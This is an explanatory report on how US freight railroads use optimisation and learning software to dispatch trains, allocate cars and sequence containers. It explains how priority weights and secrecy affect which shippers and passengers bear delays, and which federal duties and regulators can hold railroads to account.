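# Accountability for AI freight dispatching that outsiders cannot audit

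## What freight dispatching decides and who depends on it

Freight dispatching is the hour-by-hour work of allocating a railroad's track among trains. A dispatcher, the railroad employee who authorises train movements over a stretch of line, decides which train goes and which waits. Other staff make similar choices. Terminal managers decide which container the crane lifts next, and car distribution offices decide which customer gets the empty freight cars. Software recommends or makes some of these decisions. The people affected mostly work for somebody else and rarely see how the decisions are made.

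More than 600 freight railroads operate in the United States, but a few very large ones, which regulators call Class I railroads, own most of the network. The Congressional Research Service counts six of them in *The Surface Transportation Board (STB)* (2025). Railroads carry nearly 30 percent of the country's freight, measured by weight times distance, according to *Freight Rail* (2022), a study by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

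### The meet, the container and the empty car

*Long Freight Trains* (National Academies, 2024) cites a 2007 industry estimate that about 70 percent of the North American main line is single track. Trains run both ways on it, so when two approach each other, one has to pull into a siding, a short parallel track, and stop while the other goes by. Railroaders call this a meet.

When an eastbound grain train and a westbound container train have to pass each other on a line with a siding every ten miles, the dispatcher generally puts whichever arrives first into the siding so that the other can run through without stopping. The National Academies' *Capacity Modeling Guidebook for Shared-Use Passenger and Freight Rail Operations* (2014) describes this as ordinary practice and explains why making an exception to favour one train delays several others. To let a fast train overtake a slow one on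 the same line, the dispatcher has to hold the slow train until the fast one catches up from two sidings back and then gets two sidings ahead, and nothing can move in the opposite direction during that time.

Large railroads rank their trains, usually in six or so tiers, with passenger trains and some container trains near the top and coal and grain lower down. In practice, according to the guidebook, everything below the highest tiers tends to run first come, first served. So a train that sat in a siding was not necessarily held for a favoured one, and the official ranking is a poor guide to what happened on a given night. A timetable may not help much either. The National Academies' *Slotted Schedules for Corridors with Mixed Freight and Passenger Operations* (2026) notes that long-distance trains in the United States do not routinely keep to precise schedules. The dispatcher therefore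 has to settle many meets as the trains run.

Train length can determine which train waits before the dispatcher makes any decision, because a train longer than a siding cannot wait in it. In simulations that the National Academies reviewed in 2024, adding even a few overlength trains to a line without long sidings effectively gave those trains priority, and shorter trains waited while the long ones ran through. Anyone asking why a train waited may therefore need to question the manager who approved the other train's length hours earlier in a different office.

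According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Certification of Dispatchers* (2024), dispatchers route trains, protect workers on the track, and weigh a maintenance crew's need for time against the next train's arrival. They work through a computer-aided dispatching (CAD) system, which displays the line and carries their instructions. Some of these systems include a movement planner, which calculates which trains should wait. The agency adds that railroads have cut the number of dispatchers and that each one now covers more territory. This leaves dispatchers less time for each decision and, presumably, more reason to accept the computer's plan.

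Crane time and train space are scarce at a container terminal. If a truck driver comes for a container at the bottom of a stack of three, the crane operator can move the two above it now, or first serve four drivers whose containers are on top. If a train has room for 200 containers and 230 are ready, 30 have to wait for the next departure. More than one choice may be sensible in each case, but the person or program that chooses decides whose goods arrive late and perhaps who pays for the extra storage.

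Car supply, the allocation of empty freight cars among customers who request them, is the plainest rationing problem. Many customers own or lease their cars, but others depend on the railroad's. At harvest, three grain elevators might each ask for 100 cars in a week when the railroad can supply only 180. It could give each elevator 60, fill the oldest order first, favour the elevator that loads fastest, or send the cars wherever the freight pays best. There is a business case for each rule, but the choice determines which elevators go short and by how much. GAO reported that the number of cars Class I railroads own or lease fell from about 358,000 in 2011 to about 243,500 in 2021, although some railroads attributed the decline to customers owning more of the cars themselves.

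These choices affect one another. A train that waits at too many meets reaches the terminal late, its containers miss the next train, and the empty cars it was hauling arrive at the elevator after the loading crew has gone home. By then it can be hard to tell which decision caused the delays.

### Who bears the result

An outside party is anyone affected by a dispatch decision who does not control the system that produced it. The largest group is shippers, such as power plants, grain companies, chemical makers and retailers. Some shippers are "captive", meaning that only one railroad serves them and they cannot affordably switch to trucks or barges.

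In interviews with GAO, rail customers said poor service had led to production shutdowns and forced them to move freight to trucks at a higher price. One coal power plant switched to natural gas, in part because its expected coal had not arrived. Others complained about demurrage, the charge for keeping a freight car or container beyond the free time allowed. If a railroad delivers a week's cars all at once, the customer may be unable to unload them in time and then owe demurrage. Some said railroads had billed them for delays the railroads caused, and they had to dispute the bills one by one.

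GAO chose its 28 interview groups for their range of views, so they are not a representative sample. The complaints concern service in general after years of cuts to staff and locomotives, and do not tie a particular loss to a particular meet or car order. A shipper who wants to hold someone accountable for a decision has to make that link, usually with less information than GAO had.

Passenger operators have better figures. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, runs mostly on track owned by freight railroads, and these "host" railroads decide which trains go first. Federal law gives Amtrak trains preference over freight except in an emergency. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Quarterly Report on the Performance and Service Quality of Intercity Passenger Train* (2026) shows that 62 percent of long-distance passengers reached their stop within 15 minutes of schedule between January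 and March 2026. On the Southwest Chief, between Chicago and Los Angeles, only 39 percent did. Freight train interference was the largest cause of host-responsible delay on five of the six Class I hosts, and interference from other passenger trains was the largest on the sixth, CPKC. Over the twelve months to June 2026, late passengers on long-distance routes arrived 95 minutes late on average, according to the preliminary count in Amtrak's *Host Railroad Report* (2026).

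Amtrak attributes 65.7 percent of its delay minutes on the six big host railroads to the hosts. That total includes delays from signal failures and temporary speed restrictions, which dispatchers cannot eliminate, so it is not a measure of bad dispatching. Even the "freight train interference" category covers any delay from a freight train, whether or not the dispatcher had a better option. Amtrak also supplies the data behind the federal report, so that report is not an independent check on Amtrak's own figures.

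Trains' *Class I railroads see red over Amtrak's views on passenger train preference* quotes the freight railroads' objection that sparing a passenger train a one-minute delay could delay a freight train by an hour, with further delays spreading across the network. The railroads also point out that Amtrak once told the federal regulator that letting the freight train through first is sometimes more efficient. The claim about delays is plausible because an overtake ties up a single-track line, but whether efficiency excuses delaying the passenger train is a legal question.

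Commuter railroads face the same congestion without the legal preference. Metra, which serves the Chicago area, has to negotiate with its host railroads for any priority. Its lines cross other railroads' tracks at 34 places where only one train can pass at a time, and 662 passenger trains had to get through them on one weekday in 2023.

Connecting railroads, often small local companies, collect cars from a large railroad and take them the last few miles. When the large railroad's train is late, the small railroad may have a crew on duty with nothing to haul, and the wait counts toward the federal limit on the crew's working hours. The customer may well blame the small railroad for the delay because it makes the delivery.

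Some outside parties have no dealings with the railroad. Sensors at seven Houston road crossings recorded 11,700 blockages in the summer of 2023, a fifth of them longer than ten minutes. Drivers and ambulance crews there never bought anything from the railroad, so they have no bill to dispute or contract to enforce.

### Terms of carriage, and two regulators

A shipper's grounds for complaint depend first on the terms under which its freight moves. A tariff is a railroad's published list of prices and conditions, open to any customer. Freight moving under a tariff is covered by the common carrier obligation, the railroad's legal duty to provide service on reasonable request. A contract is a private agreement with one customer, and such contracts have been confidential since 1980, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Two factories on the same branch line can therefore be served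 by the same train under different terms, and neither can read the other's contract. If the railroad has promised one of them faster handling, that promise might be the only reason the other's cars were held in the yard.

A service commitment is a promise about timing, frequency or volume, and may appear in a contract, tariff or service plan. Without one, "late" has no fixed meaning. GAO gave the example of a shipper that used to get service five days a week and might now get two. The shipper is worse off, but the railroad has broken a commitment only if it had promised more frequent service.

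Two federal agencies divide the oversight. The Surface Transportation Board (STB) is the economic regulator, with authority over rates, practices and service. Its five members hear evidence from the parties and issue decisions, somewhat like a court, though the board can also open some investigations itself. Its staff has always numbered between 100 and 200. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) regulates safety. It inspects railroads, investigates accidents and can impose penalties. The FRA would handle a case in which a dispatcher let two trains onto the same piece of track. A complaint that a dispatcher kept trains safely apart but made the same customer's train wait every night would belong, if anywhere, with the STB.

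The FRA sets the standard for Amtrak's punctuality, under which 80 percent of a train's passengers should arrive on time, and publishes the results. The STB can investigate a train that falls short for two quarters in a row, and can award damages if it fell short because a host railroad failed to give it preference.

### What it takes to hold a decision to account

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about European government by the Dutch public administration scholar Bovens, sets three conditions for accountability: someone must be obliged to explain and justify what they did; a forum, such as a court, regulator or auditor, must be able to question the explanation and judge it; and a consequence must be possible. This meaning is narrower and more useful here than the common one, in which "accountability" is often a compliment for an organisation that seems open or well-meaning.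 *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later scholarly work, divides the relationship into the same steps and allows for rewards as well as penalties.

Each part of Bovens's definition excludes something that could be mistaken for accountability. A railroad that posts its train rankings online is transparent, but Bovens does not count transparency alone as accountability, because nobody in particular has to examine the rankings. Consulting shippers before changing a car-ordering rule does not count either, because accountability in this sense concerns past conduct. STB staff hold monthly calls with the Class I railroads about service, and the value of those calls depends on what can happen when an answer is poor. The consequence does not have to be a fine, and the forum does not have to impose it, since an ombudsman with no power to punish can still get a wrong corrected.

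Bovens also allows organisations, not only individuals, to be accountable. This matters because a movement planner is software, which cannot justify itself to a regulator or pay damages, and the dispatcher on duty may only have accepted its plan. The railroad that chose and deployed the program can still owe an explanation.

All of this assumes that an outside party can get an explanation and check it. Secrecy may prevent that. For example, the railroad may refuse to show the other customer's contract or the numbers the planner uses to weigh each train's delay. The remedy is access, through a regulator's order, a court's demand for documents, or an independent expert who reads the material under a promise of confidentiality.

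The information may also be missing. The system may have saved the plan that the dispatcher accepted but not the alternatives it rejected, or the railroad may have deleted the file before anyone complained. An order to disclose can't recover missing information, so the rules must require, before any dispute arises, that certain information be recorded and kept for a set time.

Even when a railroad has recorded every input, the exact version of the software and the result, its own engineers may also be unable to explain why the model put one train ahead of another. This is a particular risk with models that learn patterns from past data instead of following written rules. More documents will not help much, but experiments might. One example is counterfactual replay, which means running the same software on the recorded inputs with one fact changed, such as the owner of the train, to see whether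 the decision changes.

Outsiders may be unable to get a fact about freight trains because it was not recorded or because the railroads that have it do not publish it. Amtrak told the National Academies' 2024 committee that longer freight trains were making its own trains later, but the committee could not fully check the claim because Amtrak's delay records do not include the length of the freight train involved. Some freight railroads do track the length of their trains, and gave GAO figures, but no overall data are public, so much of this information is in effect secret. A shipper who asks a railroad for information and is flatly refused cannot tell whether the railroad has it.

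## How dispatching software chooses what goes first

A movement planner needs each train's position, the layout of the track and some figure for the cost of delay. A railroad that uses one therefore has this information when it makes a dispatching decision, even if it saves none of it. An outsider who understands the calculation knows to ask for these inputs.

### From train positions to a plan

*DISPLIB* (Kloster, Luteberget and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation in a form general enough to fit many railways and comes with test problems, some taken from live dispatching systems. For each train, the planner needs its position, its possible routes, the shortest time it needs on each section of track, any earliest departure time, and the time after which it counts as late. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) lists similar inputs for a system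 that Germany's main track operator is piloting. That planner also uses track closures and the routes that signalling equipment has already set.

Every plan must then meet hard constraints. A train cannot enter a section of track until the tail of the previous train has cleared it. No train can cover a section faster than its minimum time, and none can wait in a siding too short for it. The software cannot choose a plan that breaks any of these constraints, however little delay the plan would cause.

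A commercial preference can also be entered as a fixed requirement, and an auditor who asked only for the priority weights would miss it. *Solving train scheduling problems* (Mannino, 2025) gives an example from the team that designed Union Pacific's planner. It is 9:00, and one train must leave a station at exactly 9:10. Another train could leave at any time, but would occupy the same track for 18 minutes. If it goes first, the other cannot leave until 9:18, so the planner rejects that order without comparing any costs. The 9:10 departure might be a real limit, or it might be a preference that somebody entered as a requirement.

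When two trains need the same track, one has to go first, so each conflict is a choice between two orders. Twenty conflicts allow more than a million combinations. To avoid listing them all, the planner settles one conflict at a time and works out the earliest time each train could then arrive. It drops a partial plan once even those earliest arrivals would be worse than a complete plan it already has. In a small example of Mannino's, two trains would arrive at times 80 and 90 if neither got in the other's way. One order makes the arrivals 80 and 110, and the other makes them 85 and 90. If both trains count equally, the second order is better because its arrival times add up to 175 instead of 190.

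Real problems are much larger and must be solved quickly. Kloster and colleagues put the usual limit at one or two minutes, and Mannino at 22 seconds. Mannino's team gave a leading commercial solver a problem with only six trains, each with about 213 possible routes. After ten minutes, the solver had not shown that its best plan was close to the best possible. The team therefore divides the network into small clusters and uses a simplified map that shows each cluster as a single point. The planner first schedules trains on the map, then checks whether each cluster can keep to those times. If a cluster cannot, the planner adds a condition and tries again.

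The German system has 60 seconds to find a plan, and passes it on only if it is provably within 10 percent of the best possible. Several plans that hold different trains may fall within that margin. Somebody could check a railroad's claim that its software found the best plan, provided the railroad saved the margin along with the plan.

The planner makes a new plan as trains move and conditions change. If it runs once a minute, a 40-minute wait spans 40 plans, and the plan in the file may not be the one that put the train in the siding, so an auditor needs the whole sequence. Even that may not be enough if the railroad plans neighbouring areas separately, as the German operator does. Zieger and Richta illustrate a case in which one area keeps a train waiting for two others because it has not received the next area's change to their order, a delay unrelated to the weights.

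### The numbers that settle a meet

Among the plans that meet the hard constraints, the planner looks for the one with the lowest total cost. In its simplest form the calculation is:

total cost = the sum, over all trains, of priority weight × minutes late

Suppose a grain train and an intermodal train, which carries containers, have to pass on single track. The grain train would lose 40 minutes in the siding and the intermodal train would lose 15. The railroad has given the grain train a weight of 3 and the intermodal train a weight of 10.

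| Train that waits | Weight | Minutes lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain | 3 | 40 | 120 |
| Intermodal | 10 | 15 | 150 |

The planner chooses to make the grain train wait, even though this causes 25 more minutes of delay than the alternative, because the railroad has valued a minute of intermodal delay at more than three times a minute of grain delay. If the railroad lowers the intermodal weight to 8, both plans have a weighted delay of 120, and below 8 the intermodal train waits instead, although the trains, the track and the safety rules haven't changed. Whoever sets the weights is therefore making policy about whose freight runs late, and may never have worked as a dispatcher.

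Other settings can have as much effect. In the formula that Kloster and colleagues use, a train's delay adds no penalty until it passes a threshold. If the railroad allows the grain train 30 minutes of slack, only ten of its 40 minutes of delay count, and the penalty for holding it is 30. The intermodal weight would then have to fall below 2 before the order changed. More slack in a train's schedule reduces the penalty for delaying it, whatever its official rank.

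The formula can also add a fixed penalty for passing a threshold. Suppose there is no slack, but the wait would push the grain crew past its legal working hours, and the railroad sets a penalty of 50 for that. The total penalty for holding the grain train rises to 170, so the intermodal train waits. Some planners use only fixed penalties, for example at zero, three and six minutes late. A train that has passed the last step can then lose another hour with no added penalty, so the formula provides no incentive to hurry it.

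Where the planner measures lateness also matters. Mannino's slides describe a penalty for lateness calculated only at a few points, such as the last station, while the German system counts delay at every customer stop in its area. A passenger train that runs late all day but recovers before its last station could look punctual under the first method despite scoring poorly under the second.

*Self-Organizing Railway Traffic Management* (2026) reports simulations of a system in which each train proposes its own plan and has to estimate how heavily delay counts for the others. The researchers score the results for 93 trains in both plain and weighted minutes. The two scores can disagree, as they do in the grain example, so outsiders cannot tell from a railroad's published total of delay minutes what its planner was minimising. An auditor of such a system might also have to collect the weights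 train by train.

A planner cannot run without weights, thresholds and penalties, so these settings must exist, and the main obstacle at this stage is that they are secret. Union Pacific's ranking of Amtrak and premium intermodal trains is one such setting. The settings can also change. In Union Pacific's *OptRail’s Advanced Movement Planner successfully in operation* (2021), the railroad and its supplier advertise a mathematical approach that "allows flexibility when modelling the rail operator's goals". That flexibility is useful to a railroad, but an auditor needs dated settings because this year's are poor evidence about a train that waited last year.

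### Empty cars and buried containers

Railroads can treat the distribution of empty cars as a minimum-cost flow problem. The model has points with spare cars, points that need them, and links between the two, each with a cost per car. No point can send more cars than it has. The model adds a penalty for each car a customer ordered but did not get. The program looks for the movements with the lowest total of haulage costs and penalties.

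Take the three grain elevators that want 100 cars each from a supply of 180. Yard A holds 100 of the cars and yard B holds 80. The costs per car are invented:

| | Elevator X | Elevator Y | Elevator Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| From yard A | $200 | $300 | $500 |
| From yard B | $400 | $250 | $450 |

If every missing car carries the same $1,000 penalty, the cheapest plan sends all of A's cars to X and all of B's to Y. Z gets nothing because it is the most expensive place to reach and nothing in the model spreads the shortage across destinations, even though nobody decided to cut Z off. If the railroad raises the penalty for Z to $1,250, B's 80 cars all go to Z and Y gets nothing. The plan changes once Z's penalty passes $1,200, because a car from B costs $200 more to send to Z than to Y.

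A minimum for each customer would prevent such extremes. If every elevator must get at least 40 cars, X gets 100, the others get 40 each, and the haulage cost rises from $40,000 to $48,000. The fairer division costs $8,000 more in the model, and a railroad that declined to pay that amount could be asked to explain its decision.

A working model would also track time, since a car that is free on Tuesday is no use to a customer who needed it on Monday. Even so, computers can quickly find exact solutions to pure minimum-cost flow problems with thousands of cars. Lack of computing time is therefore a weak excuse for an odd allocation, although extra conditions can make the problem harder.

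The orders themselves may be predictions. In *Railroads ramp up the use of artificial intelligence* (Gunnoe, 2024), a Union Pacific spokeswoman describes how AI could be taught to predict shipping patterns so that the railroad can supply equipment in advance. If such a forecast underestimated Z's harvest, the cars could already be elsewhere when Z placed an order. An auditor who checked only the allocation would find that the program had worked correctly.

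At a container terminal, too, the result depends on what the program minimises. Suppose that the driver whose container is beneath two others is waiting with four drivers who want containers from the tops of stacks, and that each crane move takes two minutes. The crane makes seven moves in any order, so a program that minimises moves rates every order equally. The five drivers wait 34 minutes in total if the crane serves the other four first, and 50 if it digs out the buried container first. A program that minimises total waiting will therefore leave the driver with the buried container until last. If more drivers keep arriving for containers that are easy to reach, it may never serve that driver, unless it gives each minute of waiting more weight as the wait gets longer.

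Railcars on a dead-end yard track present a horizontal version of the same problem, because a locomotive must pull out the cars nearest the switch before it can reach the others. The number of possible moves grows very quickly with the number of tracks and cars, which is one reason researchers have tried using machine learning to plan them.

### Fixed rules, optimisers and learned policies

The oldest kind of dispatching software follows fixed rules, such as first come, first served, or passenger trains before coal. Anyone with a copy of the rules can check whether the program followed them. But the software typically resolves conflicts one at a time, so a sensible choice at one siding can cause trouble at later ones. Zieger and Richta add that it is hard to measure how good the overall result is when software uses rules.

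An optimiser, the kind of planner described so far, compares effects across the whole area, and its priorities are numbers that a person can read. A learned policy comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a program tries moves in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for good results, and adjusts itself to increase that reward. The resulting policy may contain millions of internal values, none of which is the weight given to a grain train. The designers express their priorities through the reward and the choice of practice cases, but the finished policy may not follow either faithfully.

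Zieger and Richta chose optimisation because their employer, DB InfraGO, must not discriminate between the train companies that use its tracks. They argue that a machine-learning system is "mainly a black box" whose choices are hard to explain or to prove best. With an optimiser, DB InfraGO can at least show how far a plan is from the best possible. The argument is persuasive, but the proof covers only the objective that somebody wrote down, and an optimiser with unfair weights will still discriminate. There are also ways to test a learned policy without understanding how it works internally.

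Their own system combines an optimiser with a machine-learning model trained on earlier results. The model generates speed profiles for some trains as a good starting point, which the optimiser can discard. But because the optimiser has only 60 seconds and a 10 percent margin, the starting point could affect which acceptable plan it finds, so an exact replay would need the model too.

Three papers from 2026 give an idea of what learned policies can do. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026) tests such policies in Flatland, an open-source simulator that represents a railway as a grid. One policy decides when each train may enter the network, and another chooses at each switch whether the train keeps to its route, takes a different one or stops. The policies learned largely by imitating a slower search program. The researchers ran 50 episodes at each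 of five levels, with between 7 and 80 trains, and compared the policies with four other methods: a greedy rule, a planner from the winning entry in Flatland's 2020 competition, a rule-based method for avoiding deadlock, and an earlier learned policy.

With 7 or 10 trains, every method except the greedy rule did about equally well. In heavier traffic, the new method got more trains to their destinations than any other. With 80 trains, about half arrived, no more than 5 percent got stuck in a deadlock, where trains block one another and none can move, and most of the rest never set out. The competing methods were designed for trains of different speeds. They did worse here than in their original papers because every train ran at the same speed, which made the traffic denser.

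Castagna and colleagues prioritized getting trains to their destinations without deadlock over reducing delay, and delay grew with traffic. They also explain that a train is cancelled when the policy keeps it waiting until it no longer has time to finish, not through a decision to cancel it. On a real railroad, a shipper who asked who had cancelled the train would get a log of short waits that each looked reasonable.

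The other two papers concern freight yards. Zhao and Geunes (2026), in *A Novel Hybrid Heuristic–Reinforcement Learning Optimization Approach*, combined hand-written rules with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each possible move, to assemble outbound trains with as little locomotive travel as possible. They generated 60 random yards with access from one end, then gave each a second entrance and a second locomotive to make 120 cases. On the 20 small one-ended yards, the method's plans were on average 3.05 percent worse than the best possible, and it took 117 seconds, compared with 21 for an exact solver. On six medium yards, it matched the exact solver's results in about the same time. The exact solver found nothing within 12 hours for the other 14 medium yards or the 20 large ones. The learned method produced plans for all of them in a few minutes, but nobody can say how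 good those plans were because the best answers are unknown.

The same researchers then tried a neural network on a related problem, collecting all the cars for one destination on one track in as few moves as possible. In *Optimization of the Railcar Assignment Problem Using Zone-based Double Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao and Geunes, 2026), the exact solver finished only 7 of 30 generated yards within 24 hours, all of them small. On those seven, the neural network averaged 4.71 moves and the exact solver 4.42, a gap of 5.71 percent, but the network took 93 seconds while the solver took nearly two hours. On large yards, with 30 tracks and nine destinations, the network took 214 seconds on average.

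The reward in that paper subtracts a point for every move and adds points for joining cars with the same destination. It does not account for customers or departure times, so one company's cars could be sorted last every night without lowering the score. Hand-written rules also join cars before and after the neural network runs, so an auditor who asked why a car had moved would first have to find out which component moved it.

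All three studies tested problems simpler than those of a working railroad. Flatland's largest test uses a grid of 35 by 30 cells, and the yard studies used randomly generated cars with no late arrivals or breakdowns. None of them includes crew hours, contracts or customers with different claims to priority. The public test problems from real networks include one with 505 trains and about 51,000 possible train operations. Some of the best current methods could not fully solve these problems. In a competition that ended in April 2025, no team found a proven best answer to every problem in the ten minutes allowed for each. The three studies still suggest that learned methods are useful where exact ones run out of time, and yards are a likely place for them to enter service. Their use there would raise the third obstacle, because the railroad would have a full record of a decision and still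 be unable to explain it.

### What railroads have in service

Union Pacific has the best-documented system in the United States. Its dispatchers use CADX, a computer-aided dispatching system the railroad built itself. According to Union Pacific's *Team Effort Leads to Successful Computer-Aided Dispatching Cutover*, dispatchers at 73 desks in nine locations use it to set signals and switches and issue authorities. OptRail, a company Mannino co-founded, supplied the Advanced Movement Planner, the part of CADX that plans where trains should meet and pass on a network with about 1,000 trains running at any time. Mannino reports that the planner was in use in all 12 of the railroad's operating regions by the fall of 2021.

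The published accounts differ on whether the planner advises dispatchers or acts on its own. The railroad's announcement says it identifies plans for trains. Transport Journal's *New system to manage train movement* adds that in some cases it may correct a problem without involving the dispatcher. Luteberget and Mannino (2026) call it an "automatic dispatching tool" and explain that it includes a separate check for deadlocks, a pressing problem on American lines with long freight trains. The planner probably does both, carrying out routine decisions unless somebody intervenes. None of these accounts explains who may override it or whether a dispatcher has to give a reason.

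That gap affects what the log can prove. If a dispatcher has to accept each plan, the log should show a human decision. If plans take effect by default, a missing override might mean that the dispatcher agreed, was busy elsewhere or never noticed. Stagl, managing editor of the trade magazine Progressive Railroading, writes that CADX reduces the number of transactions a dispatcher has to make. This frees the dispatcher to keep trains moving, but it probably also leaves fewer records of human judgement.

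Software that both decides and acts has been in use elsewhere for some time. *An optimized, automatic TMS in operations in Roma Tiburtina and Monfalcone stations*, by Foglietta, Leo and colleagues, describes a system at two large Italian stations that chooses routes and times for trains and implements them. In the German pilot, the software only makes recommendations, which appear in a separate window. A dispatcher who agrees with one telephones the signal setter, the person who controls the local signals. Under the planned design, the dispatcher and signal setter will both be able to accept or reject a recommendation on screen. Dispatchers can already rate recommendations with a thumbs up or down, but the ratings are anonymous, so no one could tell from them who disagreed with a particular plan.

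Union Pacific also uses software at earlier stages of planning. A block is a group of cars that travel together for part of their journey, and Block Optimizer looks for ways to form blocks earlier so that cars need less sorting. Hjelm (2025), in *Fewer Stops, Faster Service*, credits the railroad with eliminating more than 7,000 car-handlings a day since 2023 and saving customers 168,000 hours. The second figure is the first multiplied by 24 hours, the approximate saving Hjelm gives for each handling. It does not show which customers gained, or whether any got slower service. A newer tool, Train Optimizer, recommends how to combine blocks into trains, and an experimental one, Bowl Planner, helps yard staff build blocks. Sanders (2025), in *The Next Frontier in Predictive, Proactive Railroading*, describes a wider project in which the planning system updates routes as conditions change. If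 one of these plans causes a car to miss a train, the movement planner's calculation does not count that car as having had to wait.

The railroad's Terminal Command Center covers the yards. In late 2024, Gunnoe described it as a dashboard that calculates the knock-on effects of staff decisions, and said AI-generated "turn-by-turn directions" would follow. By May, Rocker (2025) was telling customers in *Status of the Railroad* that it gave frontline managers recommendations for train movements.

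Other large railroads have published much less. INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, lists train dispatching, train building and equipment ordering among the projects of BNSF's analytics team in its profile *BNSF Railway*, but does not describe the tools. Wabtec, a large supplier of railroad equipment and software, gave Kloster and colleagues data from a live dispatching system, but their paper does not name the railroad. *How Freight Railroads Use AI for Safety & Efficiency*, from the Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade group, gives an example from each of the six Class I railroads. Most involve sensors, cameras and drones, and none sets train priority. Those railroads may still use software in dispatching, since a movement planner can work entirely by optimisation and a railroad might not call it AI.

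| System | What it plans | Recommends or executes | Who can override it, in published accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Movement Planner (Union Pacific) | Meets and passes | Plans, and acts automatically in some cases | Not stated |
| Block Optimizer (Union Pacific) | Which cars travel together | Recommends | Planning staff, apparently |
| Train Optimizer (Union Pacific) | Which blocks form a train | Recommends | Not stated |
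| Bowl Planner (Union Pacific) | Building blocks in yards | Assists staff; experimental | Not stated |
| Terminal Command Center (Union Pacific) | Movements at terminals | Recommends | Frontline managers, apparently |
| BNSF's dispatching tools | Not described | Not stated | Not stated |
| ADA-PMB (DB InfraGO, pilot) | Train order, track and line changes | Recommends | Dispatcher and signal setter |
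| OptRail system (two Italian stations) | Routes and times through the station | Executes | Not stated |

Learned policies may become more common in dispatching. Princeton Consultants' *AI in Rail 2024-2026* (2026), a survey of senior rail managers, found that AI was creating the most value in inspection, customer service and administration. But 38 percent of those surveyed expected it to have a great or transformational effect on scheduling and routing by 2028. That figure is a forecast, and the firm that collected it advises on such projects.

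Automation also affects some figures that regulators use. Union Pacific (2022), describing its methods to the STB, said it had automated the process of placing trains in "hold" status, replacing a manual evaluation for its reports on trains held. The change may well have made the counts more consistent, but anyone who relies on those reports to show how often trains were held needs to know what rule the software uses to classify a train as held and when that rule took effect.

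## Finding the duty that applies and the party that answers

A shipper would not yet have a case if it discovered that a movement planner gave its grain train a weight of 3 and a container train a weight of 10. Railroads may rank trains, and the U.S. Code's *Car utilization* provision (§ 10722) lets them charge a premium for special levels of service. The shipper has to find a duty that the delay breached and the party that owes it.

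### Matching the decision to a duty

Finding the duty starts with the terms that covered the freight on the day it was late. If the freight moved under a private contract, the STB has no authority over the dispute. Under § 10709, the dispute goes to a state or federal court unless the parties agreed otherwise.

Those terms can change even for the same traffic. Navajo Transitional Energy Company (NTEC), a coal producer owned by the Navajo Nation, shipped most of its export coal on BNSF under a contract until the end of 2022, and then under BNSF's common carrier rates. NTEC sued in federal court over the 2022 service, and a judge sent the dispute to arbitration (Stephens, 2023, *Federal judge orders BNSF and coal producer to arbitrate dispute*). NTEC took its complaint about 2023 to the STB, although it concerned the same mine, railroad and port.

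The STB and its predecessor exempted most container traffic from regulation decades ago, so a container shipper first has to persuade the board to lift the exemption.

For other freight, most of the duties are in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, and the section numbers here refer to that title.

| Duty | Forum | Who may complain | What the complainant must prove | Do the railroad's reasons matter? |
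|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service on reasonable request, § 11101(a) | STB, or a court for damages | Anyone | A reasonable request that the railroad did not meet | Yes, but the complainant need not prove a motive |
| Service as published, § 11101(e) | STB, or a court for damages | Anyone | The published terms, and service that fell short of them | Hardly |
| Adequate car service and reasonable car rules, § 11121 | STB | Anyone; an "interested person" for an equipment order | Inadequate service or an unreasonable rule | Yes |
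| Reasonable rules and practices, § 10702 | STB | Anyone | A practice, and why it is unreasonable | Yes |
| No unreasonable discrimination, § 10741 | STB | Anyone, but not over another carrier's traffic | Different prices for like service in similar circumstances | Yes |
| Preference for Amtrak, § 24308 | STB, or a federal court if the Attorney General sues | At the STB: Amtrak, other intercity operators, host railroads, and states or others that Amtrak runs trains for | For damages, poor punctuality that a failure to give preference caused | Only an emergency or an earlier STB exemption |
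| Safe delivery of goods, § 11706 | State or federal court | Whoever holds the claim under the bill of lading | Goods sound at origin and damaged on arrival, and the loss | Only a few fixed excuses |
| Contract promises, § 10709 | Court or arbitrator | The parties | The promise and the breach | Depends on the contract |

Under the U.S. Code's *General authority* section (§ 11701), the STB cannot dismiss a complaint just because the complainant suffered no direct damage, so a trade association could challenge a car-allocation rule that no single member wants to fight alone. Only those who suffered a loss can recover damages, and they have to file with the STB within two years of delivery. A court can also hear a damages claim, although judges often refer the question of what is reasonable to the STB.

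The STB can open an investigation itself, but only into matters of national or regional significance, so one customer's nightly wait in a siding is unlikely to qualify. The STB has to finish the investigation within a year, and any remedy applies only to future conduct.

The people stuck at Houston's blocked crossings are in a worse position. They could file a complaint, but none of these duties protects road traffic. State law may not help either. In 2022, the Ohio Supreme Court held that federal law overrides the state's limit on how long a train may block a crossing.

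### Duties that need no look inside the software

Outsiders can most easily show that a railroad breached a duty when its reasons hardly matter, because they don't need to examine the software. Suppose a railroad's tariff promises to fill car orders in the order received, but its program sends the cars wherever haulage is cheapest. A grain elevator that ordered first and got no cars needs only the tariff, the order dates and the delivery records to show the breach.

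Section 11101 also requires the railroad to promptly give its rates and service terms to anyone who asks. For grain and fertilizer, it must publish them and keep them open to inspection. It must give recent customers 20 days' notice before changing its rates or terms. A priority weight is probably not a "service term", since the railroad offers its customers transportation, not a method of planning it. But if the railroad wrote an allocation rule into its tariff, it could not change the rule without notice by editing a penalty in the program.

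Liability for damaged goods also depends mainly on the condition in which they arrive. In 1964 the Supreme Court held a railroad liable for a load of melons that arrived spoiled, even though a jury had found that the railroad handled them without negligence. The railroad had not proved that the melons' own nature caused the damage. A shipper whose produce rots on a siding can rely on the same rule without knowing why the train waited. Claims for freight that arrives late but undamaged are harder to win, because the shipper usually has to show that the delay was unreasonable.

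### Car supply and unequal treatment

A railroad must furnish adequate car service, which the U.S. Code (2015) defines to include the movement and distribution of cars and locomotives as well as their supply. It must also set and follow reasonable rules for that service.

Elevator Z, which got none of the 180 cars in the earlier example because it was the most expensive to reach, would have a decent argument that the rule was unreasonable. It might also cite the U.S. Code's *Switch connections and tracks* section (§ 11103), which requires a railroad to supply cars without discrimination to a shipper whose own track connects to the line. The railroad would reply that it treated every missing car alike. Z's best answer is that guaranteeing each elevator 40 cars would have cost only $8,000.

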